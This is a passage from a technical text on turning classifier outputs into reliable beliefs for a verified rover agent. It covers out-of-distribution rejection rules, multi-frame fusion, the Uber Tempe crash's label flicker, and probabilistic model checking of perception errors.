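The theorems cover every possible kind of unfamiliar input, and Fang and colleagues note that some of their conditions may not hold in practice. Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, reply that the negative results are partly due to a strict definition of learnability. Uniform learnability requires a single number of examples that is enough in every case. If the number can vary by case, several of the negative results become positive.

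That helps the theory, but an assessor can't do much with it. The calculation that gave 598 examples requires no knowledge of the classifier, whereas a number that depends on the case is useful only to someone who knows which case applies. A bound on missed forklifts requires test frames that contain forklifts, and it doesn't apply to mannequins.

### Rejecting errors and unfamiliar inputs together

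A gate can get better at detecting unfamiliar inputs and still let more wrong beliefs reach the agent. *Augmenting Softmax Information for Selective Classification with Out-of-Distribution Data* (2022) reports that improving detection often directly worsens performance on the joint task of rejecting both unfamiliar inputs and likely errors on familiar ones. This happens because a single score has to rank both problems on one scale. A person half hidden behind a rack is a familiar input that the classifier is unsure about, while the forklift is an unfamiliar input that it scores confidently. If the rover can report "unknown" in only 10% of frames, a score that rejects more forklifts may reject fewer half-hidden people.

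Narasimhan and colleagues and Franc and colleagues start from slightly different objectives and arrive at the same form of rule. The abstraction layer should reject an input when

r(x) + β·g(x) > λ

where r(x) is the expected cost of a wrong answer if the input is familiar, and g(x) is how many times more probable the input is among unfamiliar inputs than among familiar ones. The weight β depends on how serious it is to accept an unfamiliar input, and λ sets the overall strictness. With β = 0, the rule reduces to Chow's.

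For the belief "no person", r(x) is 100 times the person score, so a λ of 0.5 gives the same threshold as before, 0.005, when g(x) is zero. The table compares this rule, using an illustrative β of 0.05, to separate limits of 0.005 on the person score and 8 on g(x).

| Person score | g(x) | r(x) + 0.05·g(x) | Weighted sum | Separate limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.004 | 1 | 0.45 | no person | no person |
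| 0.004 | 6 | 0.70 | unknown | no person |
| 0.001 | 9 | 0.55 | unknown | unknown |
| 0.0001 | 9 | 0.46 | no person | unknown |

The second frame is moderately risky and moderately unfamiliar, but the separate limits accept it because it exceeds neither limit. An earlier rule, SIRC, multiplies the two kinds of evidence. When the classifier is almost certain, one factor is close to zero, so the product can stay small even for a very unfamiliar input.

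Franc and colleagues compared such rules on ImageNet using a combined penalty for errors and accepted unfamiliar images, averaged over all acceptance rates, where lower is better.

| Rule | SSB-hard (near) | NINCO (near) | Textures (far) |
|---|---|---|---|
| maximum softmax score | 17.5% | 13.6% | 12.2% |
| g(x) alone | 14.3% | 16.7% | 13.2% |
| SIRC with g(x) | 14.3% | 12.7% | 10.5% |
| weighted sum | 6.4% | 7.4% | 4.4% |

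The weighted sum performs far better, but this result relied on data that a designer may not have. Franc and colleagues estimated g(x) from an unlabelled mixture in which half the images were unfamiliar and came from the same collection as the test images. When they replaced this estimate with ordinary gate scores, most of the advantage disappeared, and on SSB-hard the best weighted sum they list scored 17.4%, about the same as softmax alone. Narasimhan and colleagues, using only familiar data on ImageNet, found clear gains over earlier methods on five of eight collections. On the other three, including textures, their best version did worse than the plain softmax score.

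The rover could collect a mixture of its own, because its log contains whatever has turned up in the store. The designer trains a second classifier to tell logged frames from an equal number of known familiar ones. If R is the odds it gives that a frame came from the log, and a share π of the log is unfamiliar, then

g(x) = (R − (1 − π)) / π

With π = 0.02, g(x) is 26 when R is 1.5, 2 when R is 1.02, and 1 when R is 1.00, so an error of 0.02 in the odds can change g(x) by 1. When unfamiliar frames are this rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors, and separate limits are more sensible because the designer can test each one alone.

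If the log shows that forklifts now appear every week, the designer can label those frames, add a fourth class to the classifier, and then repeat the calibration and the tests.

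## Combining frames into a lasting belief

Thresholds, temperatures and gates all work on one frame at a time. The rover's camera takes ten frames a second, and a person standing still in the corridor can score 0.91 in one frame and 0.88 in the next. Because the upper threshold is 0.9, the agent receives "person", then "unknown", then perhaps "person" again. Combining several frames can steady the belief and reduce errors, though it usually reduces errors by far less than a simple calculation suggests.

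### How a flickering belief disrupts the agent

An agent typically creates an event whenever it adds or drops a belief, and each event can trigger a plan, as Bordini, Hübner and colleagues (2026) explain in *Encapsulating Reactive Behaviour in Goal-based Plans for Programming BDI Agents*. A change from "person" to "unknown" therefore creates two events, and a score that crosses the threshold in every frame creates 20 events a second.

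These events can pile up because a Jason agent handles only one per reasoning cycle, by default in order of arrival (Williams, *The Jason Interpreter*). If the rover worked this way, had plans for both kinds of event and completed one cycle per frame, it would have handled 100 of 200 events after ten seconds of flicker. It would then be reacting to a belief from five seconds earlier. Pantoja et al. (2016) warn in *ARGO* that events from several sensors can slow a Jason robot in this way.

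A new belief can also cancel work in progress. In *An Extended BDI Case Study Toward Campus Mail Delivery*, Parmoun and Esfandiari describe a robot that receives new perceptions every 0.1 seconds. When the robot is due to dock and sees its docking station, a plan drops all the robot's current intentions and starts docking. A guard keeps the plan from restarting during docking, so repeated sightings do no harm, but one false sighting is enough to cancel what the robot was doing. Bordini and colleagues propose plans with a "goal condition", which make the agent drop a goal once it believes the condition holds. If the rover's goal were to wait until the corridor was clear, a single false "no person" would end the wait, and a correct belief in the next frame would not restore it.

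The rover's own plans avoid these faults because the agent chooses again after each image, but its speed commands could still change ten times a second. Flicker can also prevent the call to the operator. If the agent calls after 20 consecutive "unknown" beliefs, a single "no person" resets the count, so the rover could hesitate beside a leaking steam pipe indefinitely. The rover would still satisfy the property that it eventually calls an operator if "unknown" persists, because "unknown" never persists in this case.

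### Separate thresholds for adding and removing

The simplest remedy, called hysteresis, is to set a higher threshold for adding a belief than for removing it. For example, the abstraction layer might add "person" at a score of 0.9 and keep it until the score falls below 0.7.

| Person score | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.65 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | person | unknown | person | unknown | person | unknown |
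| Two thresholds | person | person | person | person | person | unknown |

The belief now changes once instead of five times, but the agent sometimes stops needlessly. At a score of 0.7, "person" has an expected loss of 1.5, compared with 0.5 for "unknown".

For "no person", the designer has to put the gap on the safe side of the threshold. The abstraction layer should add this belief when the score is below 0.003 and remove it when the score is above 0.005. If it added the belief below 0.005 and kept it up to 0.02, the rover would drive on in frames where slowing down has the lower expected cost. The recommended setting causes no delay when the score moves clearly from one side of the gap to the other, but a corridor that always scores 0.004 can keep the rover slow for as long as the rover is there.

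Parmoun and Esfandiari's robot uses a tolerance band for its distance from the wall. It turns towards the wall when it is too far away and away from it when it is too close, and makes no distance correction in between. This prevents constant small corrections, but the command can still flicker at either edge of the band because it depends only on the current distance, not on the previous command.

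### Votes over several frames

A vote asserts a belief only when enough recent frames support it. With a majority vote over the last five frames, three frames must support a change, so the belief changes 0.2 seconds after the first of them. At an illustrative speed of 1 metre per second, the rover travels another 20 centimetres during that delay before it starts to slow down for a person.

The designer can avoid this delay by requiring five consecutive frames to add the belief "no person" but only one frame above 0.005 to remove it. The rover then waits 0.4 seconds longer before driving on, but slows down as promptly as before. One odd frame will make it drive slowly for half a second.

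Groß, Kläs and colleagues (2023), in *Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models*, measured the benefit of voting across frames, using images of German traffic signs taken from an approaching car. They added artificial rain, darkness, dirt and other defects, and gave the classifier sequences of ten frames. After each frame, they took the most common answer so far, choosing the latest of the tied answers if there was a tie. Voting reduced the average error rate from 7.89% to 5.57%. It made no difference in the first two frames, because two different answers tie and the latest one wins. By the tenth frame the error rate was 3.69%, partly because the sign was larger in the image by then.

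### Adding up the evidence

A vote treats a score of 0.004 like one of 0.000004. Accumulated log-odds keep the difference. If p₀ is the share of calibration frames that contain a person and p_t is the calibrated person score of frame t, the running total is

L_t = L_{t−1} + ln(p_t / (1 − p_t)) − ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀))

starting from L₀ = ln(p₀ / (1 − p₀)). The last term is there because every calibrated score already takes p₀ into account, and adding the scores without it would count p₀ again in each frame.

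With p₀ = 0.1, the total starts at −2.20. A frame with a score of 0.02 lowers it to −3.89, and a second one lowers it to −5.59, which corresponds to a probability of 0.0037. The abstraction layer can then assert "no person" 0.1 seconds after the first frame, although neither frame alone would have justified the belief.

The total can also move too far from zero to reverse quickly. After 100 such frames it is about −172. If someone then steps out and scores 0.97 in every frame, each frame adds 5.67, and the abstraction layer needs 30 frames to withdraw "no person". The rover travels almost 3 metres in the 2.9 seconds between the first of these frames and the thirtieth. A lower limit on the total of, say, −7 prevents this delay. The first frame with a score of 0.97 then raises the total to −1.33, a probability of 0.21, and the rover slows down at once.

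The agent should also limit the effect of extreme scores. A single frame with a score of 0.00001 lowers the total by 9.3, and offsetting it takes four frames with a score of 0.6. In *Robust Fusion for Bayesian Semantic Mapping*, Morilla-Cabello, Mur-Labadia and colleagues (2023) point out that networks are overconfident on unfamiliar data, which gives such outliers too much weight. They moderate extreme predictions and give less weight to predictions the network is uncertain about. A simpler safeguard is to cap how much any one frame can change the total.

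### Letting old beliefs expire

An agent may still hold a belief just because no new frame has contradicted it. *Stream-based perception for cognitive agents in mobile ecosystems* (2024) describes how Jason programmers can attach an expiry time to a belief. The rover can use its clock for detecting a dead camera in the same way, replacing "no person" with "unknown" half a second after the last frame that supported it. The rover then travels at most 50 centimetres while relying on the old belief.

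"Person" should last longer, perhaps five seconds after the last sighting, because someone who steps behind a rack is still there. If no usable frames have arrived by then, the abstraction layer should assert "unknown", since the passing of time isn't evidence that the person has left. Frames that the out-of-distribution gate rejects should not renew "no person". A frozen camera keeps sending the same image with new timestamps, so the abstraction layer also has to check that the image has changed.

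The table compares the delays at ten frames a second, counted from the first frame that supports the change.

| Method | Delay before asserting "no person" | Delay before withdrawing it |
|---|---|---|
| thresholds of 0.003 and 0.005 | none below 0.003, no limit in between | none |
| majority of five | 0.2 s | 0.2 s |
| five frames to assert, one to withdraw | 0.4 s | none |
| log-odds without a lower limit | 0.1 s at a score of 0.02 | 2.9 s in the example |
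| log-odds with a limit of −7 | 0.1 s at a score of 0.02 | none at a score of 0.97 |
| expiry | none | 0.5 s after the last usable frame |

A proof that covers every sequence of beliefs still holds, as it does with the out-of-distribution gate. But error rates measured on single frames no longer apply to the belief, because it now also depends on earlier frames.

### When frames repeat the same error

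In the illustrative clear-lens test, a frame with a person had a 0.003 chance of leading to "no person". If errors in different frames are independent, the probability of three such errors in five frames is

10 × 0.003³ × 0.997² ≈ 0.00000027

where 10 is the number of ways to choose three frames out of five. A majority vote would then miss a person about once in 3.7 million groups of five frames. But if all five frames repeat one error, the probability is still 0.003, and the vote has only added a delay.

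The second case is much closer to the truth, because consecutive frames of a technician crouching beside a drum show the same overalls in the same light. Even if only one error in 100 lasted for five frames, the probability from these errors alone would be 0.00003, more than 100 times the figure for independent frames.

The designer can test the independence assumption on recorded sequences by counting how often a missed frame is followed by another while the person is still in view. If errors are independent, this should happen after 0.3% of missed frames. If it happens after 60%, multiplying the error rates is pointless, and the designer should instead count how many encounters with a person led to a wrong combined belief. No realistic test could confirm the figure of 0.00000027 directly, since that would take about 11 million independent groups of frames without an error.

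The traffic-sign results are a good check on real photographs, though the defects were artificial. A vote over ten frames can fail only if at least five are wrong. If each frame had an independent 7.89% chance of error, five or more would be wrong in about 0.055% of sequences. The measured error rate after ten frames was 3.69%, about 67 times as high. Groß and colleagues attribute the dependence between errors to conditions that change slowly or not at all within a sequence, such as dirt on the lens.

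A second look is therefore more useful if the rover first moves to a different angle, because ten more frames from the same spot may contain almost no new information.

### Why calibrated frames can give an overconfident total

Calibrating each frame does not solve this problem. Suppose the technician scores a calibrated 0.06 in every frame. Since 0.06 is below the base rate of 0.1, each frame counts as evidence against a person and lowers the total log-odds by 0.55. After six frames the accumulated probability is 0.004, and the abstraction layer asserts "no person". The rover would have slowed down for any one of these frames, but it now drives on because it has counted the same ambiguous image six times. If the frames are nearly identical, the right probability is still about 0.06.

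*On the Overconfidence Problem in Semantic 3D Mapping* (Correia Marques, Zhai and colleagues, 2023) gives a similar example with two equally common classes. If 50 nearby views each score one class at 0.51, multiplying the evidence raises that class's probability to 88%.

They tested the effect on 3D maps of rooms, in which a robot labels each small block of space by combining the views that contain it. They fitted temperatures for two networks on 21 scans and built maps of 100 other scenes. The table gives their version of the calibration error, which is averaged over the true classes so that rare objects count as much as common ones.

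| Network | Temperature fitted to | Error in single images | Error in combined map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segformer | none | 0.124 | 0.451 |
| Segformer | single images | 0.114 | 0.450 |
| Segformer | combined map | 0.546 | 0.176 |
| ESANet | none | 0.187 | 0.292 |
| ESANet | single images | 0.159 | 0.294 |
| ESANet | combined map | 0.656 | 0.177 |

Calibrating the single-image confidence scores improved them but left the maps almost unchanged. Fitting the temperature to the finished map greatly improved the map but made the single-image scores far worse. The designer therefore has to calibrate the combined score, because the thresholds divide that score into beliefs.

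Averaging the scores is less prone to overconfidence than multiplying the evidence. Fifty views at 0.51 average 0.51, and the technician's average stays at 0.06. An average over ten frames also suits the rover's lower threshold. If nine frames score 0.001 and the latest scores 0.97, the average is 0.098, so the abstraction layer withdraws "no person" immediately. Once the person has gone, the high score takes a full second to leave the average. However, averaging gains little even from independent views.

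Correia Marques and colleagues found that averaging generally performed well on their maps. Their evidence that it also helps a robot find objects is weak, because the success rate was 60.4% with averaging and 59.6% for the original system, and the standard error was about 2 percentage points.

Groß and colleagues compared ways of estimating the probability that the voted answer is wrong. Multiplying the single-frame uncertainties, which is correct only if errors are independent, gave highly overconfident estimates. Using the largest uncertainty in the sequence almost never gave overconfident estimates, but they were so cautious that this method had the worst Brier score, 0.059. The best method, with a score of 0.036, trained a decision tree on properties of the whole sequence and then measured the error rate in each of its branches on separate data. The two most useful properties were the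 share of frames that agreed with the vote and the total certainty of those frames.

The rover's designer could similarly sort recorded sequences by how many of the last five frames supported "no person", then measure how often a person was present in each group. Each encounter should count once. Groß and colleagues calculated their bounds at 99.9% confidence from groups of at least 200 samples, but many of those samples probably came from the same sequences, which would make the bounds too optimistic.

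### Changing labels in the Tempe collision

A fatal collision shows what can happen when a system discards its history each time a label changes. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group was driving itself, with a human operator at the wheel, when it struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the final seconds from the car's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The driving system was still in development and was not a formally verified agent, so the collision is not evidence for or against the reliability of proofs about verified agents.

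The system predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a goal that depended on its class. It generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. It gave objects classed as "other" no goal, treated them as stationary and ignored them unless they were directly in the car's path. A pedestrian away from a crossing had no set goal either, but the system could predict from the person's speed that they would cross, if it kept classifying them as a pedestrian. Whenever an object's class changed, the system stopped using its earlier positions.

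| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted motion |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | none, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | alternating between vehicle and other | alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
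| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane and fully in its path |

The system never classified her as a pedestrian. At 1.5 seconds before impact it planned to steer around her, but by 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible. It then suppressed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay for emergencies, so that the car wouldn't react to false alarms. At 0.2 seconds the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

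The changing labels were one part of a larger failure. The NTSB determined that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. The contributing factors included the company's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators, which the NTSB traced to an inadequate safety culture. They also included the pedestrian's crossing away from a crosswalk while impaired and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

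An object's history should not depend on its label. In the Uber crash, the woman's successive positions showed that she was crossing the road, whatever the system called her. Uber later changed its system to keep the history and to allow for pedestrians crossing anywhere. In a simulation by the company, the new software braked more than four seconds before the original time of impact, but it included other changes, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of keeping the history. Groß and colleagues cleared their stored answers only when a change of location indicated a different sign. The rover should likewise keep an object's positions and scores when its top class changes from "equipment" to "person".

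Voting on the labels would not have been enough, because a steady majority for "vehicle" or "bicycle" would still have led the system to expect movement along the lane. For the rover, the combined belief should be about what the agent needs to know, such as whether someone may be in its path, rather than which class is most common.

The other lesson is that a system should not treat an unknown object as a stationary one. NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, gives the classification at 1.5 seconds as "unknown", while the final report gives it as "other". Under either label, the system had not identified the object, yet it made a definite prediction that the object would stay where it was, which was wrong. If the rover's abstraction layer replaced "unknown" with "stationary equipment" before informing the agent, the plan to slow down would never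 run, even though the model checker had verified it.

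## Calculating the risk that the proof leaves open

The proof covers every belief the rover's agent could receive, including a false "no person", but it doesn't account for how often such errors occur. A designer can get those frequencies from the labelled test frames and combine them with the agent's decisions to calculate the probability that the whole rover does something dangerous.

### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

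In the clear-lens test, a frame with a person led to "person" with a probability of 0.900, "unknown" with 0.097 and "no person" with 0.003. Suppose the agent now looks at most three times, and stops and calls an operator if the third look also gives "unknown". The designer can describe an encounter with a person as a Markov chain, a set of states in which the probability of each next state depends only on the present one. Building it takes three steps:

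1. Fix the truth, here that a person is ahead.
2. List the situations the rover can be in: first look, second look, third look, stopped, and driving on.
3. For each look and each belief, find what the agent does on receiving that belief, and add the belief's probability to the move that results.

| Now at | Drives on | Looks again | Stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| first look | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.900 |
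| second look | 0.003 | 0.097 | 0.900 |
| third look | 0.003 | – | 0.997 |

The rover drives on at the person if any look gives "no person" after nothing but "unknown". If the looks are independent, the probability of this is

0.003 + 0.097 × 0.003 + 0.097² × 0.003 = 0.0033

The chance that it happens at least once in 300 encounters with people is 63%. When nobody is ahead, the three rates are 0.005, 0.095 and 0.900. The same method then gives a probability of 0.0064 that the rover stops needlessly.

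If conditions change and the rates for a person become 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the probability of driving on when a person is ahead becomes 0.1 × (1 + 0.2 + 0.04) = 0.124, about 37 times as high as before. The agent's plans are the same, and its proof still holds.

The independence of the looks is the weak point, because errors in neighbouring frames tend to repeat. A person who has just produced "unknown" is probably hard to see, so the next look is more likely to be wrong than an average one. If the rates after an "unknown" were 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, the rover would drive on with a probability of

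0.003 + 0.097 × (0.1 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.017

which is five times the first answer. The designer can measure these rates on recorded encounters and use them for the second and third looks.

A pocket calculator is enough to calculate the risk for three looks. For larger systems, engineers use a probabilistic model checker, such as PRISM or Storm, which takes a Markov chain and a requirement in temporal logic and returns the probability that the requirement holds.

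### Precision, recall and stopping for a pedestrian

The rover's chain ends when the rover drives on, before any collision. Calculating what happens next requires states that include position and speed. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) does this for a simulated car approaching a spot on the pavement that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The car must stop just before the spot if there is a pedestrian, and must not stop there otherwise. It must never stop earlier.

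The road has 65 cells, and the spot is beside the 57th. At every step the classifier labels the spot again, and the car can change its speed by at most one cell per step. If the label is "pedestrian", the car follows a controller built to be provably correct for that case. If the label is "object", it slows to a speed of 1, and if the label is "empty", it accelerates to its maximum.

In one of their confusion matrices, the classifier labels a pedestrian correctly 10 times out of 15, as an object twice and as empty three times. A car that starts at a speed of 10, with 10 as its maximum, has to slow down at every opportunity. The first nine labels can be "pedestrian" or "object", since the car slows down for both, but the last must be "pedestrian". The probability that it stops in the right place is therefore

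(12/15)⁹ × 10/15 = 0.0895

The paper prints this result as 0.895, with the decimal point in the wrong place. The car stops for about one pedestrian in eleven, although the classifier recognises two out of three. Accuracy counts all misclassifications equally, but in this situation calling a pedestrian an object does no harm until the last step, while calling the spot empty even once leaves the car going too fast to stop.

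Badithela and colleagues then varied precision and recall. Recall is the share of pedestrians that the classifier labels correctly, and precision is the share of its "pedestrian" labels that are correct. For a recall r and a precision p, they gave the other two classes, objects and empty spots, a combined false-alarm rate of r(1/p − 1), divided equally. A recall of 0.9 with a precision of 0.6 means that 30% of each class gets the label "pedestrian". A recall of 0.6 with a precision of 0.9 reduces this to about 3%.

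High recall with low precision made the car more likely to stop for a pedestrian but less likely to pass an object or an empty spot without stopping. The car is required to do both, so maximising recall, as engineers often do for safety, does not satisfy every requirement. A higher starting speed made the car less likely to stop for a pedestrian, because it had fewer steps in which to recover from a wrong label.

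Their formula matches the usual definition of precision only if the three classes are equally common. The chain doesn't require equal frequencies, because it uses the rate of each label given the true class. The frequency of pedestrians matters only when the designer averages over many encounters.

### Comparing thresholds by what the rover does

The rover's designer can use the chain to choose between pairs of thresholds. For each pair, they count the beliefs on labelled frames, put the resulting rates into the chain and calculate how often the rover fails to stop for a person and how often it stops needlessly. The table uses illustrative rates to compare the current pair with pairs that have a stricter or looser threshold for "no person".

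| | Strict | Current | Loose |
|---|---|---|---|
| person ahead: "unknown" | 0.099 | 0.097 | 0.090 |
| person ahead: "no person" | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
| nobody ahead: "unknown" | 0.295 | 0.095 | 0.035 |
| nobody ahead: "no person" | 0.700 | 0.900 | 0.960 |
| selective risk | 0.63% | 0.53% | 0.57% |
| drives on at a person | 0.0011 | 0.0033 | 0.0110 |
| stops needlessly | 0.033 | 0.0064 | 0.0052 |

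The selective risk is nearly the same for all three pairs, but the probability of driving on toward a person varies tenfold. The strict pair has the highest selective risk because it withholds many correct "no person" beliefs, so errors make up a larger share of the beliefs that remain.

Most of the strict pair's needless stops come from three "unknown" beliefs in a row, which happens in 2.6% of empty stretches. A test of single frames can't show this effect.

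Suppose one encounter in ten involves a person, and the penalties are 100 for driving on when a person is present, 5 for a needless stop and 0.5 for each slowdown. The expected total penalty over 1,000 encounters is then 335 for the strict pair, 114 for the current one and 155 for the loose one. The strict pair has the lowest total only if the penalty for driving on when a person is present is more than about 1,100.

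If a regulator instead required the probability of driving on at a person to be below 0.002, only the strict pair would qualify. The designer could reduce the delays by changing the agent to allow five looks instead of three. Again assuming independent looks, this would lower the probability of a needless stop from 0.033 to 0.009 and leave the probability of driving on at a person at 0.0011. The designer would then have to model check the new plan and calculate the final figures from fresh frames.

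### A guard for an aircraft's camera

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the method to an experimental Boeing system that keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network called TaxiNet estimates from a camera image how many metres the aircraft is from the line and how many degrees it has turned away from it. A controller then steers left, right or straight ahead. The aircraft must stay within 8 metres of the line and never turn more than 35 degrees from it.

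They divided the distances into five classes (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and the headings into three (straight, left and right). They used 11,108 labelled images from Boeing to compile one confusion matrix for position and another for heading. These matrices replaced the camera and the network in the model, so the model stays small however large the network is.

They also added a guard, which they extracted from the network with a decision-tree learner. On a separate set of 5,554 images, the learner searched for combinations of neuron values that occurred only when the network was wrong by more than 1 metre or 5 degrees. One such rule covered 755 images, and the network made an error this large on all of them. The guard discards any image that matches one of the selected rules, and the system takes another. After ten rejections in a row, the system aborts.

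The guard passed 9,125 of the 11,108 images, or 82.1%. On those images, heading accuracy was 76%, up from 69.99% on the full set, and position accuracy was 65.78%, up from 62.39%. The next table gives the share of correct reports for each true class.

| True class | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| heading straight | 0.675 | 0.727 |
| heading left | 0.957 | 0.955 |
| heading right | 0.516 | 0.632 |
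| far left | 0.254 | 0.303 |
| left | 0.368 | 0.439 |
| centre | 0.842 | 0.909 |
| right | 0.658 | 0.628 |
| far right | 0.356 | 0.422 |

The guard helped in most classes, but it made results worse when the aircraft was right of the line. There it rejected 407 images, 353 of which the network had classified correctly. The probability of a correct report fell from 0.658 to 0.628, and the probability of reporting "centre" instead rose from 0.339 to 0.369. The system can't switch the guard off only in this position, because the position is what the network estimates.

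Păsăreanu and colleagues found that the guard lowered the probability of both kinds of failure. They give these results as graphs, but their printed code is short enough to work through by hand. For three moves, starting on the line and heading straight, it gives these probabilities:

| Failure | Without guard | With guard |
|---|---|---|
| leaves the taxiway | 0.0091 | 0.0040 |
| turns too far | 0.0171 | 0.0076 |

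Nearly all of the risk is that the aircraft will leave the taxiway on the right. When the aircraft is heading straight, the network classifies it as heading left 30.4% of the time, and the controller responds by steering right. The network is also poor at recognising a heading to the right, so the aircraft may keep drifting right.

The guard's improvement in headings outweighs the damage it does in the one position class. With the guard, the probability of leaving the taxiway is 0.0040. It would have been 0.0037 if the reports for that class had stayed as they were. In another system, or with another controller, the damage could easily outweigh the improvement, so an assessor should ask for the guard's effect in every state.

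All these probabilities are estimated from counts, which have errors. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore used a tool called FACT to calculate confidence intervals for the two failure probabilities, at levels from 95% to 99%. The intervals were narrower with the guard. FACT couldn't get beyond three moves within two hours, whereas PRISM took less than 0.1 seconds to calculate a single probability for 29 moves.

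To get even that result, they left out every kind of error that had no examples in the data. For instance, the network never output "right" for any of the 398 far-left images. But zero errors in 398 independent images is consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true error rate of up to 0.75%. This error matters because a controller acting on it would steer a far-left aircraft further left, off the taxiway. They found that leaving out such errors barely changed the interval, but they checked this only for turning too far and only over two moves.

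The model also assumes that errors in position and heading are independent and that every image has the same chance of passing the guard. The paper's tables, however, show that 79% of images with a straight heading passed, compared with 95% of those with a left heading. The model treats repeated readings as independent too, which makes ten rejections in a row look extremely unlikely, even though glare on the lens could cause all ten.

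Above all, Păsăreanu and colleagues assume that the images the classifier sees in use come from the same distribution as the test images, with no shift over time. They call relaxing this assumption challenging but important.

### Letting the controller use the result of a check

The TaxiNet guard throws an image away if it fails. A controller could instead receive the network's answer together with the result of the check, and treat a doubtful answer more cautiously. DeepDECS, a method from Calinescu, Imrie and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete-Event Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components*, constructs such controllers automatically:

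1. Run one or more checks on every test input, and group the inputs by the results. Two checks that each pass or fail give up to four groups.
2. Count a separate confusion matrix for each group.
3. Write a Markov model of the system as if perception were perfect, then replace the true state that the controller sees with the network's answer and the check results.
4. Search for controllers that satisfy the requirements and offer the best trade-offs between the remaining goals.

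They used two checks. The confidence check passes an input if the network's confidence, after temperature scaling, is at least 0.8. The robustness check passes it if no change to the input within a small fixed distance could alter the network's answer.

In the first simulated case, a robot travels between waypoints and may collide with another moving machine. A network predicts whether the two are on a collision course, and the controller decides whether to wait. The controller must avoid collisions with a probability of at least 0.75, and within that limit it trades safety against travel time. For example, it might wait with probability 0.3 after one kind of prediction and 0.9 after another.

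The second case is a self-driving car that may ask the driver to take over. A network classifies the driver as attentive, semi-attentive or inattentive, using measurements such as eye movement and heart rate. The controller chooses visual, acoustic or vibrating alerts, and has to limit the accumulated risk and the nuisance to the driver over a 45-minute trip.

For each case, they plotted the best available trade-offs as a curve and measured its average distance from the curve for perfect perception. A smaller distance is better. The two cases use different units, so only figures in the same column are comparable.

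| Checks used | Robot | Driver |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.20 | 300.16 |
| confidence | 0.14 | 48.35 |
| robustness | 0.13 | 77.85 |
| both | 0.11 | 40.78 |

Confidence alone closed most of the gap for the driver, and adding the robustness check helped much less. This is encouraging for the rover, whose abstraction layer already has a calibrated score. Calinescu and colleagues also ran the robot's controllers in their simulator, and the measured collision rates and travel times got closer to the model's predictions as journeys got longer. That supports the calculation, but the data for the confusion matrices came from the same simulator, so the test couldn't show whether new conditions would change the results. The journal version, *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems with Deep-Learning Perception Components* (Calinescu, Imrie and Mangal, 2024), also evaluated the method in simulation.

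The rover could use a check in a similar way. Suppose a check fails for two of the three false "no person" beliefs in the clear-lens test and for 400 of the 8,100 true ones. If the agent treats "no person" with a failed check as "unknown", the probability of driving on towards a person falls to 0.0011. The strict thresholds gave the same probability but made the rover stop needlessly in 3.3% of empty stretches. The check reduces this to 0.85%. The agent could instead drive on at half speed after a failed check, but the designer would then have to add a belief and verify the plan for it.

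Calinescu and colleagues prove that adding a check never makes the best achievable controller worse, because the controller can always ignore the check. The proof assumes that the probabilities are known. In practice, each additional check can double the number of groups. With three checks, the rover's 1,000 frames with people would be spread over as many as eight confusion matrices, and some of these would contain too few frames to estimate the rates of rare errors well.

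### Intervals instead of single estimates

Three missed frames in 1,000 are consistent, at 95% confidence, with a true miss rate as high as about 0.8%. Using that rate in the rover's chain raises the probability that it keeps driving towards a person from 0.0033 to about 0.009. For larger models, *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues, 2025) replaces each estimated probability with an interval, and the model checker returns the lowest and highest probability of safe behaviour that the intervals allow.

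They first divide the system's states into bins, such as ranges of distance to an obstacle. For each bin, they calculate a binomial confidence interval for the probability that the network detects the obstacle. They divide the allowed chance of error equally among the intervals, as with several thresholds.

These intervals describe the average within a bin, and detection can change a great deal from one end to the other. In one of their tests, the probability of detection at a distance of x metres was

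1 / (1 + exp(0.1 · (x − 35)))

which is 0.62 at 30 metres and 0.38 at 40. An estimate of 0.5 for the whole bin would be much too optimistic for a car that is 40 metres away. They therefore fit a smooth curve to all the data, see how much it changes across each bin, and widen the bin's interval by that amount in both directions. Here the amount is 0.24. With bins 1 metre wide it would be only about 0.02, but each bin would then contain fewer examples and have a wider confidence interval to start with.

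Cleaveland and colleagues prove that the resulting range contains the true probability of safety, at the chosen confidence level, if the fitted curve doesn't understate how much detection varies within a bin. They tested this in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a car that brakes automatically when YOLO11, an object detector, detects a stationary car ahead. To build the model, they drove towards the stationary car 500 times at 6 metres per second and recorded 181,000 detection results. They then let the braking system act in another 500 runs, starting 50 metres away at 20 metres per second, and the car crashed in 330 of them.

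Their range contained the true probability of safety for every bin width they tried. A model with single estimates never did, and intervals without the extra widening did so only for narrow bins. However, when the bins are wide, the ranges become so wide that they are of little use to a designer.

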